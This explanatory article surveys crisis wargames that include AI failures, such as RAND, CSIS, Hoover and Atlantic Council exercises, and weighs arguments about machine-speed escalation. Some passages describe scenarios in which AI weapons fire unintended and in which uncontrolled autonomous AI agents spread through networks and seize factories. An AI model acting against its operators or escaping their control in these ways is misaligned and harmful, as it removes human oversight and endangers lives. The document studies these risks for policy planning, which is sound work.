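# Tabletop exercises simulating AI incidents in great-power crises

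## What a crisis exercise is and which ones have included AI failures

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which people play officials, hear a briefing about an invented emergency, and decide what their government should do. Armed forces have worked this way for well over a century. Lieutenant William McCarty Little introduced wargaming at the US Naval War College in 1886, according to lecture slides from the disarmament school ISODARCO (2024). During the Cold War the practice spread from naval tactics to politics. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the US Department of Defense ran "political-military" games to study how a government might fight a limited war without escalating to a nuclear one.

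In the 2020s organisers began to write artificial intelligence (AI) incidents into these emergencies, meaning harm or danger that an AI system causes against the intentions of the people operating it. In these scenarios, a weapon with AI software fires when nobody wanted it to, a machine reports an attack that is not happening, or AI programs spread through computer networks and nobody can stop them. The usual setting is a confrontation between nuclear powers, mostly the United States and China, less often NATO and Russia. Researchers disagree about what in such a crisis would push the rivals towards war. Some point to the speed at which machines act, some hold that people still make the decisions that matter, and others worry most about leaders who do not know who or what has struck them. Exercises let researchers watch people face the problem, though they also disagree about how closely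 players' choices resemble those of real leaders.

Strictly, a tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario, while in a wargame an opponent or a set of rules determines the consequences of the players' decisions. Many organisers use "wargame" for both.

### How a session runs

RAND runs a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although experts dispute the definition. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions that need no preparation. Ten to 16 players sit as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. Players represent the interests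 of their office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.

Organisers divide an exercise into moves, or turns, and RAND's have two. In the first, a subject expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes their questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the options their staffs have prepared and the likely results of each, until they have a recommendation for the president. In the second turn, the organisers introduce new facts, usually worse ones, and the discussion starts again. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with present-day politics and technology unchanged except where the briefing says otherwise. In longer games, organisers also introduce news during a move, which designers call an inject.

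Adjudication is the process of deciding what the players' choices lead to. In the Cold War political-military games, a group called Control adjudicated between a Blue team and its adversary, Red. The proceedings of a Naval War College forum on adjudication, by Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, cover methods ranging from free adjudication by subject experts to a computer model, STORM. Other organisers skip adjudication and write every turn in advance. In RAND's two-hour sessions, for example, players get the same second briefing whatever they recommended in the first.

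The exercise ends with a debriefing. RAND's facilitator asks the players to judge their first-turn choices in hindsight, and some groups also "backcast", working out what a government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or soften it. Notetakers record the discussion. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report, the public account of the exercise. Smith and colleagues looked for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that they found missing. An after-action report of this type is therefore the analysts' selective summary of a discussion rather than a count of votes.

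### Who or what the players face

In a discussion exercise such as RAND's, the players debate a situation among themselves, and there is no opponent to react.

In a two-sided wargame, a second team plays the rival, and each team has to respond to what the other does. William & Mary's *Ba's Maze* is the after-action report of one such game, a university exercise between the United States and China that included no AI failure. In the first move, an American special forces team killed four Chinese military advisers in the Philippines, and the Red team had to decide how China would respond. RAND also used live opponents in the wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Wong, who led that work, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it,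 and all sides have autonomous systems. China's side also had a central AI system called Laoshi that advised commanders, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Much of the appeal of two-sided play is that it can surprise its own designers. Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

No two runs of such a game are alike, which makes them hard to compare. A 1.5-sided game is a compromise in which the players believe they face a thinking opponent, but the organisers have fixed the opponent's moves beforehand. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two such exercises in 2023 and reported them in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, all with at least ten years in national security, acted for a fictional Green State whose treaty ally, Orange State,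 has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. In round one, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In round two, Purple hit an Orange airfield and naval base with missiles, killing four Green advisers. In round three, it attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields. Only Green's responses are evidence of how crises escalate, because Purple would have escalated whatever Green did.

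CSIS also divided its players at random into two groups and gave them the same information, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces. Researchers call the feature they vary, here that knowledge, the treatment. Because the groups are assigned at random, a consistent difference between their choices is probably due to the treatment. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*, at Stanford University, had used the same method in an earlier series of exercises on cyber operations and nuclear stability.

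*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a crisis exercise involving an AI weapon. The 214 players, who came from universities, intelligence, the armed forces and government, formed 48 teams. Each team advised a US president whose aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules of engagement (when forces may fire) for a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams were randomly told that the weapon was either highly accurate or less so and, separately, were randomly given a well-trained or poorly trained crew. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed members of the militia. Teams then planned their response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were, which was also assigned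 at random.

This makes eight combinations, with six teams for each if the researchers spread them evenly. The players decided as teams, so the experiment has 48 sets of decisions to compare. That is a good deal fewer than the number of players, but still far more than a single discussion provides. In *Play to prevent*, the European Leadership Network urges governments and funders to pay for more games of this experimental type, because they produce evidence about behaviour.

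### Escalation by choice, by accident and by misreading

Escalation means that a conflict grows in violence or scope. In 1965 Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs from cold war to a final nuclear "spasm", as the journalist Joshua Keating recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Governments sometimes escalate deliberately because they expect the other side to give way. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation: accidental escalation, which begins with an event that nobody intended, and inadvertent escalation, which begins with a deliberate act that the other side finds more threatening than intended.

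Sacks uses the example of a naval blockade. Suppose a navy closes off a port with uncrewed ships and switches them to a mode in which they fire on any foreign vessel that comes too close. If the software mistakes a distant trawler for an intruder and sinks it, the escalation is accidental. If the navy turns on this mode only to show resolve, but the other side reads it as the start of an attack and fires first, the escalation is inadvertent. If an admiral orders the ships to sink the trawler as a warning, it is deliberate. The first and last cases look the same to the other government, since in both the ships have sunk a trawler. Attribution is the problem of working out which has happened and who or what was behind it.

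Most exercises that include an AI failure script the accident and leave the rest to the players. They test whether the players then escalate the crisis further, deliberately or inadvertently.

### What goes wrong with the AI

A weapon misfire is the simplest failure to stage, and Hoover has run games in which it happens to the American side and to the Chinese side. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, players took the American side. In the session that Keating joined in autumn 2025, Americans played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. A Chinese naval commander asks them for permission to turn on an AI hub that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. The players can choose a "human in the loop" setting, in which a person must approve each proposed use of force. Later in the script, the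 system fires on an American vessel and kills US soldiers. In both games, the side whose weapon misfired knows that the weapon was its own.

An AI system can contribute to a crisis without firing a weapon, by giving leaders false warnings or intelligence that they then act on. Keating reports that Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, worries that an enemy could contaminate the data AI systems use to assess threats, or that fabricated video could sway the people deciding whether to strike. The danger would be greatest in nuclear command, where leaders may have only minutes to decide. The European Leadership Network mentions a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command systems by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The institute also ran a broader simulation of AI crises in Washington on 8 April 2025, which it describes in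 *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

Uncontrolled agents are AI programs that pursue a goal on their own and that no one can call back. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack turns vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems against their users, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The US government cannot tell who did it, and China is among the suspects. In the second briefing, set a week later, players learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents that have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. There is no opposing government to negotiate a ceasefire with.

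Organisers often include a rival's sudden AI advantage alongside these failures, although no AI malfunctions in that scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that opened with intelligence that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. The side that fears falling behind may do something drastic while it still can. CSIS's game also fits this category because its experimental treatment was players' knowledge of the rival's AI.

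### The main exercises

The table gives the year of play where the organisers state it, and otherwise the year of publication.

| Host and year | Players and runs | Crisis | AI failure | Whose decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, published 2020 | One game; no player number in RAND's summary | China against the US and its allies in East Asia | None scripted; autonomous systems on all sides | China, the US and allies | RAND |
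| CSIS, 2023 | 29 players, two exercises | Fictional nuclear rivals quarrel over a small ally | None; rival's AI level known or unknown | Green State, the ally's protector | CSIS |
| Hoover and Stanford, published 2024 | 214 players in 48 teams | US carrier group and Chinese militia near Taiwan | Weapon misfire | US National Security Council | Lamparth and colleagues |
| RAND, Two Moonshots, published 2025 | Six runs | US–China race to AGI | Rival's sudden advantage | Advisers to the US president | Predd and colleagues |
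| RAND, Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 players over four runs | Cyberattack on the US, China among the suspects | Uncontrolled agents | US Principals Committee | Smith and colleagues |
| Hoover, autumn 2025 | Several groups; no total given | US–China naval standoff over Taiwan | Weapon misfire | Chinese military leadership | Keating |

RAND's series is by far the largest by number of sessions. When RAND published its first after-action report in October 2025, its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 sessions over the previous year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that works out to 13 or 14 players each. The six runs of Two Moonshots and four of Robot Insurgency account for only ten of the 52. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is a later report on a biological threat, and RAND mentions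 "hundreds" of simulations on an undated web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Serving US officials played in Robot Insurgency; RAND invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. All eleven players in the fourth session were current or former officials, while nine of the twelve in the third were junior analysts.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. The participants discussed five possible futures for AI up to 2030, including a contest between two AI superpowers and a superintelligence that nobody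 can control. The workshop was more a discussion of long-range scenarios than a crisis game.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with RAND's European arm and the Canadian research institute Mila on three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the crisis was a case of misuse and did not centre on a great-power confrontation.

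In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played through an Arctic crisis against an AI playing Russia, according to *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In an earlier game, the basis for *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the institute had an AI system stand in for the US National Security Council against a human China team.

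## The view that machine speed escalates a crisis before leaders can act

Some researchers hold that speed is the main danger in a crisis between AI-equipped powers. They argue that a small clash could become a large one within minutes, even if nobody wants a war and every weapon follows its instructions, because the two sides' instructions would be interacting for the first time. Leaders would learn of the fighting only after ships had been hit.

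### The flash crash comparison

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the American stock market. On 6 May 2010, falling share prices erased nearly a trillion dollars of value in minutes, though most of it returned the same afternoon. Regulators traced the fall to a program that was selling a very large number of futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Futures prices began to recover only after the exchange's software had halted trading for five seconds.

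Every program in that loop followed its owner's instructions. Regulators have since installed circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but Scharre argued in *Foreign Policy* (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed one for military software, which would automatically narrow what AI systems may do once fighting passes a set intensity. But unlike an exchange, which can stop every trader at once, a navy can stop only its own weapons, and it would lose ships if its rival kept firing.

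The comparison with the stock market is better evidence that such a spiral can happen than that it is likely. Ships and missiles take time to travel, and ammunition runs out. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) wrote that a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine was empty, and that other weapons with the same software could fail in the same way. Cyber operations resemble the stock market more closely. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation expects defenders in cyber and electronic warfare to leave people out of the decision, because they would lose if they waited for a person.

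### How a clash could outrun the people in charge

The process starts with a sensible decision to automate defences, because a ship's crew cannot deal by hand with a dozen missiles arriving together. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 militaries have fielded automated defences since the early 1980s, including shipboard guns that an operator can switch to an algorithm when too many threats come in.

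Jamming and competition both push militaries to delegate more than defence to machines. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in any war, which would soon make drones that depend on remote pilots useless. He thinks the pressure of large-scale combat would probably override any self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy. Competition adds to the pressure because deciding faster than the enemy can let a force seize the initiative. The political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts this, but he said at a seminar described in Sullivan's *Risky Business* that faster fighting brings quicker losses as well as quicker wins.

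Once both sides have delegated decisions to machines, the machines react to each other. Suppose a Chinese drone closes in on an American uncrewed boat to photograph it. The boat's software classifies the approach as a threat and jams the drone. Software on a nearby Chinese ship classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the boat, and an American system fires missiles in response. Each step follows a rule that officers on one side approved in advance. Neither navy could have rehearsed the whole sequence, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

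A captain who wants to end such an encounter can slow down, turn away or hold fire, and rely on the other captain to understand. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

Minutes matter at sea because firing first is an advantage. Shugart argues that in missile warfare between roughly equal navies the larger one usually wins, and that a smaller navy that lands a surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes. China's land-based missiles would also do the most damage to aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. A commander who believes an attack has begun, even wrongly, therefore has good reason not to wait for clarification.

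In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that leaders might turn to riskier nuclear policies if they fear that a fast conventional war could defeat them before they have time to deliberate. They might adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed) or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Hurry also makes people rely on snap judgements. Horowitz also gives the opposite argument, that software that detected a launch sooner would give a president more time, and that leaders who want to control nuclear use have strong reasons not to hand it to a machine. He concludes that there is no empirical evidence to decide between the two arguments, because militaries have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems.

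### The Cuba blockade with pre-programmed weapons

Horowitz's earlier article *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines what leaders give up when they delegate. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, his analysis focuses on how autonomous weapons can speed up operations and reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. He illustrates the problem by imagining the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with pre-programmed weapons enforcing the American blockade.

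In the real crisis, President Kennedy drew a line in the ocean and then used discretion in enforcing it. On 25 October the Soviet tanker Bucharest reached the line, identified itself by radio and sailed on to Cuba. Kennedy had decided against boarding it, partly to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. Weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed would have attacked the Bucharest, unless their programmers had anticipated that a tanker might pose no danger and that the president might want to wait.

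The programmed blockade does have an advantage. Khrushchev could doubt that Kennedy would order an attack on a Soviet ship, but a weapon that fires without further orders removes that doubt and leaves the decision to the captain approaching the line. Strategists have long recognised this way of making a threat believable, and compare it to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. It works only if the other driver sees the wheel go. A Soviet captain cannot see an American ship's software, and Moscow might take an American announcement for a bluff, in which case the blockade would start the war it was meant to prevent.

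### RAND's wargame of 2020

In the RAND wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the designers asked whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. The game set China, whose commanders had an AI adviser called Laoshi, against the United States and its allies. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a turn-by-turn account drawn from RAND's full report.

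China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, which made little difference because the carrier was not very modern. Then the American and Japanese fleets, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. China only watched the exercise.

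China next tried a limited blockade of Japan, with one destroyer blockading one port on AI instructions. The Americans could not see its purpose, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided they had put up with enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

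These were the first deaths, and Yuna Wong told RAND that it was "a different game after that". China fired a mass of missiles at the two fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the sequence above, however, speed is less visible than two other causes, which would have been dangerous at any pace. The Americans had time to study the lone destroyer but could not work out what it was for, because a machine had proposed it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also points out that it is psychologically easier to attack something with nobody aboard. Shooting down a drone may have looked like a low-risk way for China to apply pressure, but it prompted a response that killed a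 submarine's crew.

RAND also compared the mix of people and machines on each side. RAND reasons that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because commanders can stop to think and losses are easier to bear. The United States and Japan played roughly this way. China let machines make many of the decisions and put people in the line of fire, which RAND considers the most dangerous mix. But the allies' caution left China with the initiative, and they spent the game reacting. This supports the argument about competitive pressure, since a government that saw the same result would have a reason to delegate more to machines next time.

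### Autonomy settings as signals

RAND found that players also changed the degree of human control over their systems during the conflict to show resolve and commitment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (*Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 2018) describes the usual scale of control, which comes from Human Rights Watch. It runs from a human in the loop, to a human on the loop, who supervises and can step in as the machine selects and engages targets, to a human out of the loop, who cannot step in.

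The reasoning is the same as in the Cuba blockade. A fleet whose missile defences fire automatically will defend itself whatever its government feels about the consequences. An enemy who knows this should keep away, but it is hard to make sure the enemy knows. Shugart, writing four years later about drones and uncrewed ships, says that one government can verify the position and markings of another's craft and whether they carry visible weapons. He thinks it probably cannot verify whether a remote pilot or software is in control, or what rules the machine follows when threatened. China's passive response to the American and Japanese exercise is only one move in one game, but it is what one would expect if China had missed the signal.

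Changing a weapon's level of autonomy to send a message also changes what the weapon does. If the rival decides to back down and one of its aircraft strays too close on the way home, a fully autonomous weapon has no operator who might have held fire. RAND's players concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment to defend them.

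### One game, with machines its designers invented

One objection is that all this comes from a single game. No military had a system like Laoshi for RAND to copy, so people had to make up how the machines would behave, including how fast they would act and what odd orders they might give. The game's fast, strange escalation may therefore reflect how designers wrote the machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that the course of a wargame depends on who plays it, and RAND calls its report exploratory.

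Wong answers that the game surprised its designers. Before play, her team had speculated about a future in which robots destroyed one another and nobody cared or even noticed. Instead, a conflict that began with uncrewed losses went on to include human ones, a sequence nobody had written down beforehand. The players also chose the autonomy settings, and the American and Japanese side decided to sink a crewed submarine. The designers' assumptions about machines cannot account for those choices.

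This is a fair defence of the game as a way of discovering a danger, but it does not show how often the danger would arise. RAND asked for more games at both the operational and strategic levels to find that out. Later research has studied other questions. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), published the same year, compared remotely operated with fully autonomous combat vehicles, but it examined how well they fought in company-sized battles, not whether a crisis grew. CSIS randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and Lamparth and colleagues varied an AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither varied how much time the machines left for people to decide. A direct test would give the same crisis to two sets of teams and let only one set approve each shot before the consequences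 arrived.

One recent wargame came close to the right conditions for testing this view. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes a two-day game that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran in November 2025 with former American military, intelligence and defence officials, scholars and industry experts. The American team had long-range underwater drones controlled by AI, and the Chinese team was imposing an air and sea quarantine on Taiwan. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Shortly afterwards the frigate blew up, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was responsible, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. The game ended with the two powers fighting and no sign that they would stop.

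The escalation followed from a belief about who had sunk the frigate. The players had time to form that belief and act on it, so machine speed had little to do with the escalation. The organisers also did not explore how anyone would authorise individual autonomous attacks, which is the question that matters most to the speed argument. The game does support RAND's finding about cheap targets. Chinese forces destroyed American drones with little concern that doing so would escalate the conflict, and in the Taiwan Strait the Americans lost drones faster than they could replace them.

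### Rules of the road for uncrewed systems

If machines may collide or misread each other before anyone can intervene, governments could agree in advance on how the machines should behave. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop exercise in which CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested that idea. In the scenario, a crisis around 2030, the United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea. Both powers have large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines in the area, some under remote control and others run by AI. Shugart brought a set of possible safety rules, and the expert players examined how well they would work.

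Existing rules fit uncrewed ships and aircraft badly. Some require precautions that a vessel without a crew cannot take, such as keeping a constant lookout, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* gives the example of a Russian fighter that dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. This would have violated the two countries' 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

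Shugart's proposals come in three steps:

1. The United States and like-minded countries such as Australia, Japan and the Philippines announce that their own uncrewed systems will follow a set of safety rules, and reserve the right to suspend them.
2. Washington negotiates a minimal version with China through the two countries' existing maritime talks.
3. The two governments work towards fuller commitments. Each would provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach the other's uncrewed ones, avoid blinding their navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off them.

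He also recommends standard signals and a way for an operator to show that it has lost control of a machine. That last measure is the most relevant to a flash war, because the other side would know that a strange manoeuvre had not been ordered.

The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused, or agreed and then ignored them. Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons. The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its machines to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would let Washington and its partners frame the debate and pressure Beijing. And even if Chinese machines behaved unpredictably, American ones would not add to the confusion. He compared this to driving, where a careful driver can still be hit by a reckless one but has fewer accidents than a second reckless driver would.

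The third reason is the strongest, because it does not depend on China doing anything. But it applies better to accidents than to escalation spirals. A well-behaved American drone is less likely to start an exchange, but the rules do not slow down the exchange once a Chinese machine has fired. The exercise is also not evidence for the speed argument, since it was designed on the assumption that encounters between machines are dangerous, to find which rules would help. Horowitz's proposal for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, would add a forum in which governments share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy.

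Shugart expects either side to set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, partly because the rules would restrict using uncrewed systems to show determination without killing anyone. He calls sending or shooting down a drone for this purpose a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. In RAND's game, China tried something similar by shooting down uncrewed aircraft, and the allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine.

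## The view that people still decide and AI changes little

In RAND's 2020 wargame, a human decision turned a contest of drones into a war when the allies chose to sink a crewed submarine. Researchers who doubt the speed argument think crises will usually go this way. They argue that leaders keep the important decisions for themselves, look for ways to slow events down, and continue to use diplomacy and sanctions whatever software their forces have. AI may give commanders more information and better aim, but governments would still have the same reasons to avoid war with a nuclear power.

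Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of CSIS draw this conclusion from an experiment, with one important exception. Four researchers at RAND reach it by surveying the ways AI might cause a war. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, defends a narrower version. He argues that no government will let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, but that AI is making people more likely to do so.

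### Why leaders would keep hold of the decision

Singer's case in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) is mainly political. He argues that the decision to launch would be the most important of a leader's life, and that politicians are confident in their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed giving the decision to software would face a public outcry, and an autocrat is even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Published requests are weak evidence about a country's most secret systems, but these are consistent with the rest of his argument. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the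 authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Singer thinks they agreed easily because neither would have considered anything else.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives military reasons for caution about AI, besides leaders' wish to control nuclear use themselves, and also presents the opposing case. Armed forces want weapons that work, and the difficulty of fully testing AI is a main obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Governments already plan for losing a conventional war quickly, so a fast defeat would not necessarily make them act rashly. Horowitz expects this caution to depend on how sure a government is that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack has more reason to risk automation. On that reasoning, the argument fits the United States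 better than a power with a small or exposed arsenal.

Most of this concerns the decision to launch nuclear weapons, while the speed argument is also about decisions made much lower in the chain of command. A president who would never let software launch a missile may still approve orders that let a destroyer's defences fire automatically, and may learn of the result only afterwards. Singer accepts that speed matters in another way, since boost-glide missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut the time for judging an incoming strike from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, he writes, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and the president's advisers had time to discard them, which leaders in a faster crisis may not have.

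Human control is also less reassuring if AI shapes what people believe. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could overload leaders with information in a crisis and magnify their blind spots. Horowitz describes a related danger, automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output and stop checking it for errors. He expects the bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when users think it works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little, so he suggests that the optimists and the pessimists may each be right at different times.

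### RAND's six routes to war

The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published their survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In four of the six, a leader chooses to fight:

- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see a new opportunity for aggression.
- A state attacks early because it fears that a rival's AI will soon make the rival much stronger.
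- Machines reduce the human and material cost of war, which makes aggression look easier.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a foreign conflict to divert public anger.

The remaining two are mistakes. An AI system may take military action that nobody intended, because of an accident or because its operators lose control of it. Software that advises leaders may also give them false or very hawkish advice.

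According to RAND, none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders have tended to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. International institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further.

These restraints do not work equally well against all six dangers. Fear of nuclear retaliation can stop a leader who is considering an attack, so it matters most for the four deliberate routes. It does much less to prevent an accident, because nobody decides to have one. After an accident, peace depends on leaders managing the crisis well, which is the part an exercise can examine. The conclusion also concerns what would start a war, whereas most exercises with an AI failure open with two powers already in a confrontation, which the failure only has to make worse.

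In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which fear of a rival's future strength might lead one state to attack another over AGI. They judged the probability of war low, but higher when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from gaining one. By this reasoning, the greater danger in RAND's Two Moonshots script, in which an American company reaches AGI first, would be an American attack to keep China from catching up.

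### The CSIS experiment

Jensen, Atalan and Macias ran their experiment because they thought nobody had tested the claim that AI makes crises more dangerous. They wrote that the warnings came from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant to illustrate a problem. They also thought the warnings overlooked a benefit. Governments can blunder into war when they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, so software that reduces uncertainty might help keep the peace.

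The 29 players took part in two sessions in early 2023, each making decisions for Green State. CSIS used invented countries so that opinions about China or the United States would distort the choices less. Players received the same account of the crisis, military balance and orders, which were to deter Purple State from attacking Green's ally, Orange State, without starting a wider war. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One randomly chosen group, here called the informed group, learned how far Purple relied on AI, while the uninformed group knew only that Purple had it. The two groups sat in separate rooms.

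Purple's scripted moves climbed the escalation ladder from round to round.

| Round | What Purple did | What each player decided | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed its maritime dispute with Orange, short of open attack | Three responses from a menu of 24 | None significant, in the kind of response or its intensity |
| 2 | Fired about 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base; half got through, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers | A military response, which part of Purple's military network to hit, and how likely the response was to bring nuclear escalation | None significant, in targets or perceived nuclear risk |
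| 3 | Struck Orange's bases and leaders and Green's radars, satellites, ports and bomber airfields; threatened to use nuclear weapons | As in round 2 | None significant, in targets or perceived nuclear risk; the uninformed group chose stronger conventional strikes |

The menu in round one offered six responses of each kind (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), graded from 1 for the mildest to 6 for the most severe. No player chose responses of only one kind, which CSIS takes as a sign that statecraft will survive the arrival of AI. This is weak evidence, because someone who picked three different options at random would get three of the same kind only about one time in 25. A group of 29 people picking at random would probably include at most two such players. It is more informative that the two groups chose a similar mix of responses, with similar average severity.

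The discussions also support the view that people look for ways to slow a crisis. Both groups wanted diplomacy and more surveillance of Purple's forces. The informed players talked mostly about getting clear messages to Purple's leaders and gave little attention to its algorithms. The uninformed players wanted even more diplomatic contact because they hoped it would reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI. Some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack.

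CSIS thinks such a mistake is unlikely because wars are rare, so software that learns from the past should seldom predict one. This reasoning applies to a system trained on real events, but Horowitz points out that nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on. Its developers would have to use simulated attacks, and they would decide how often those attacks occur.

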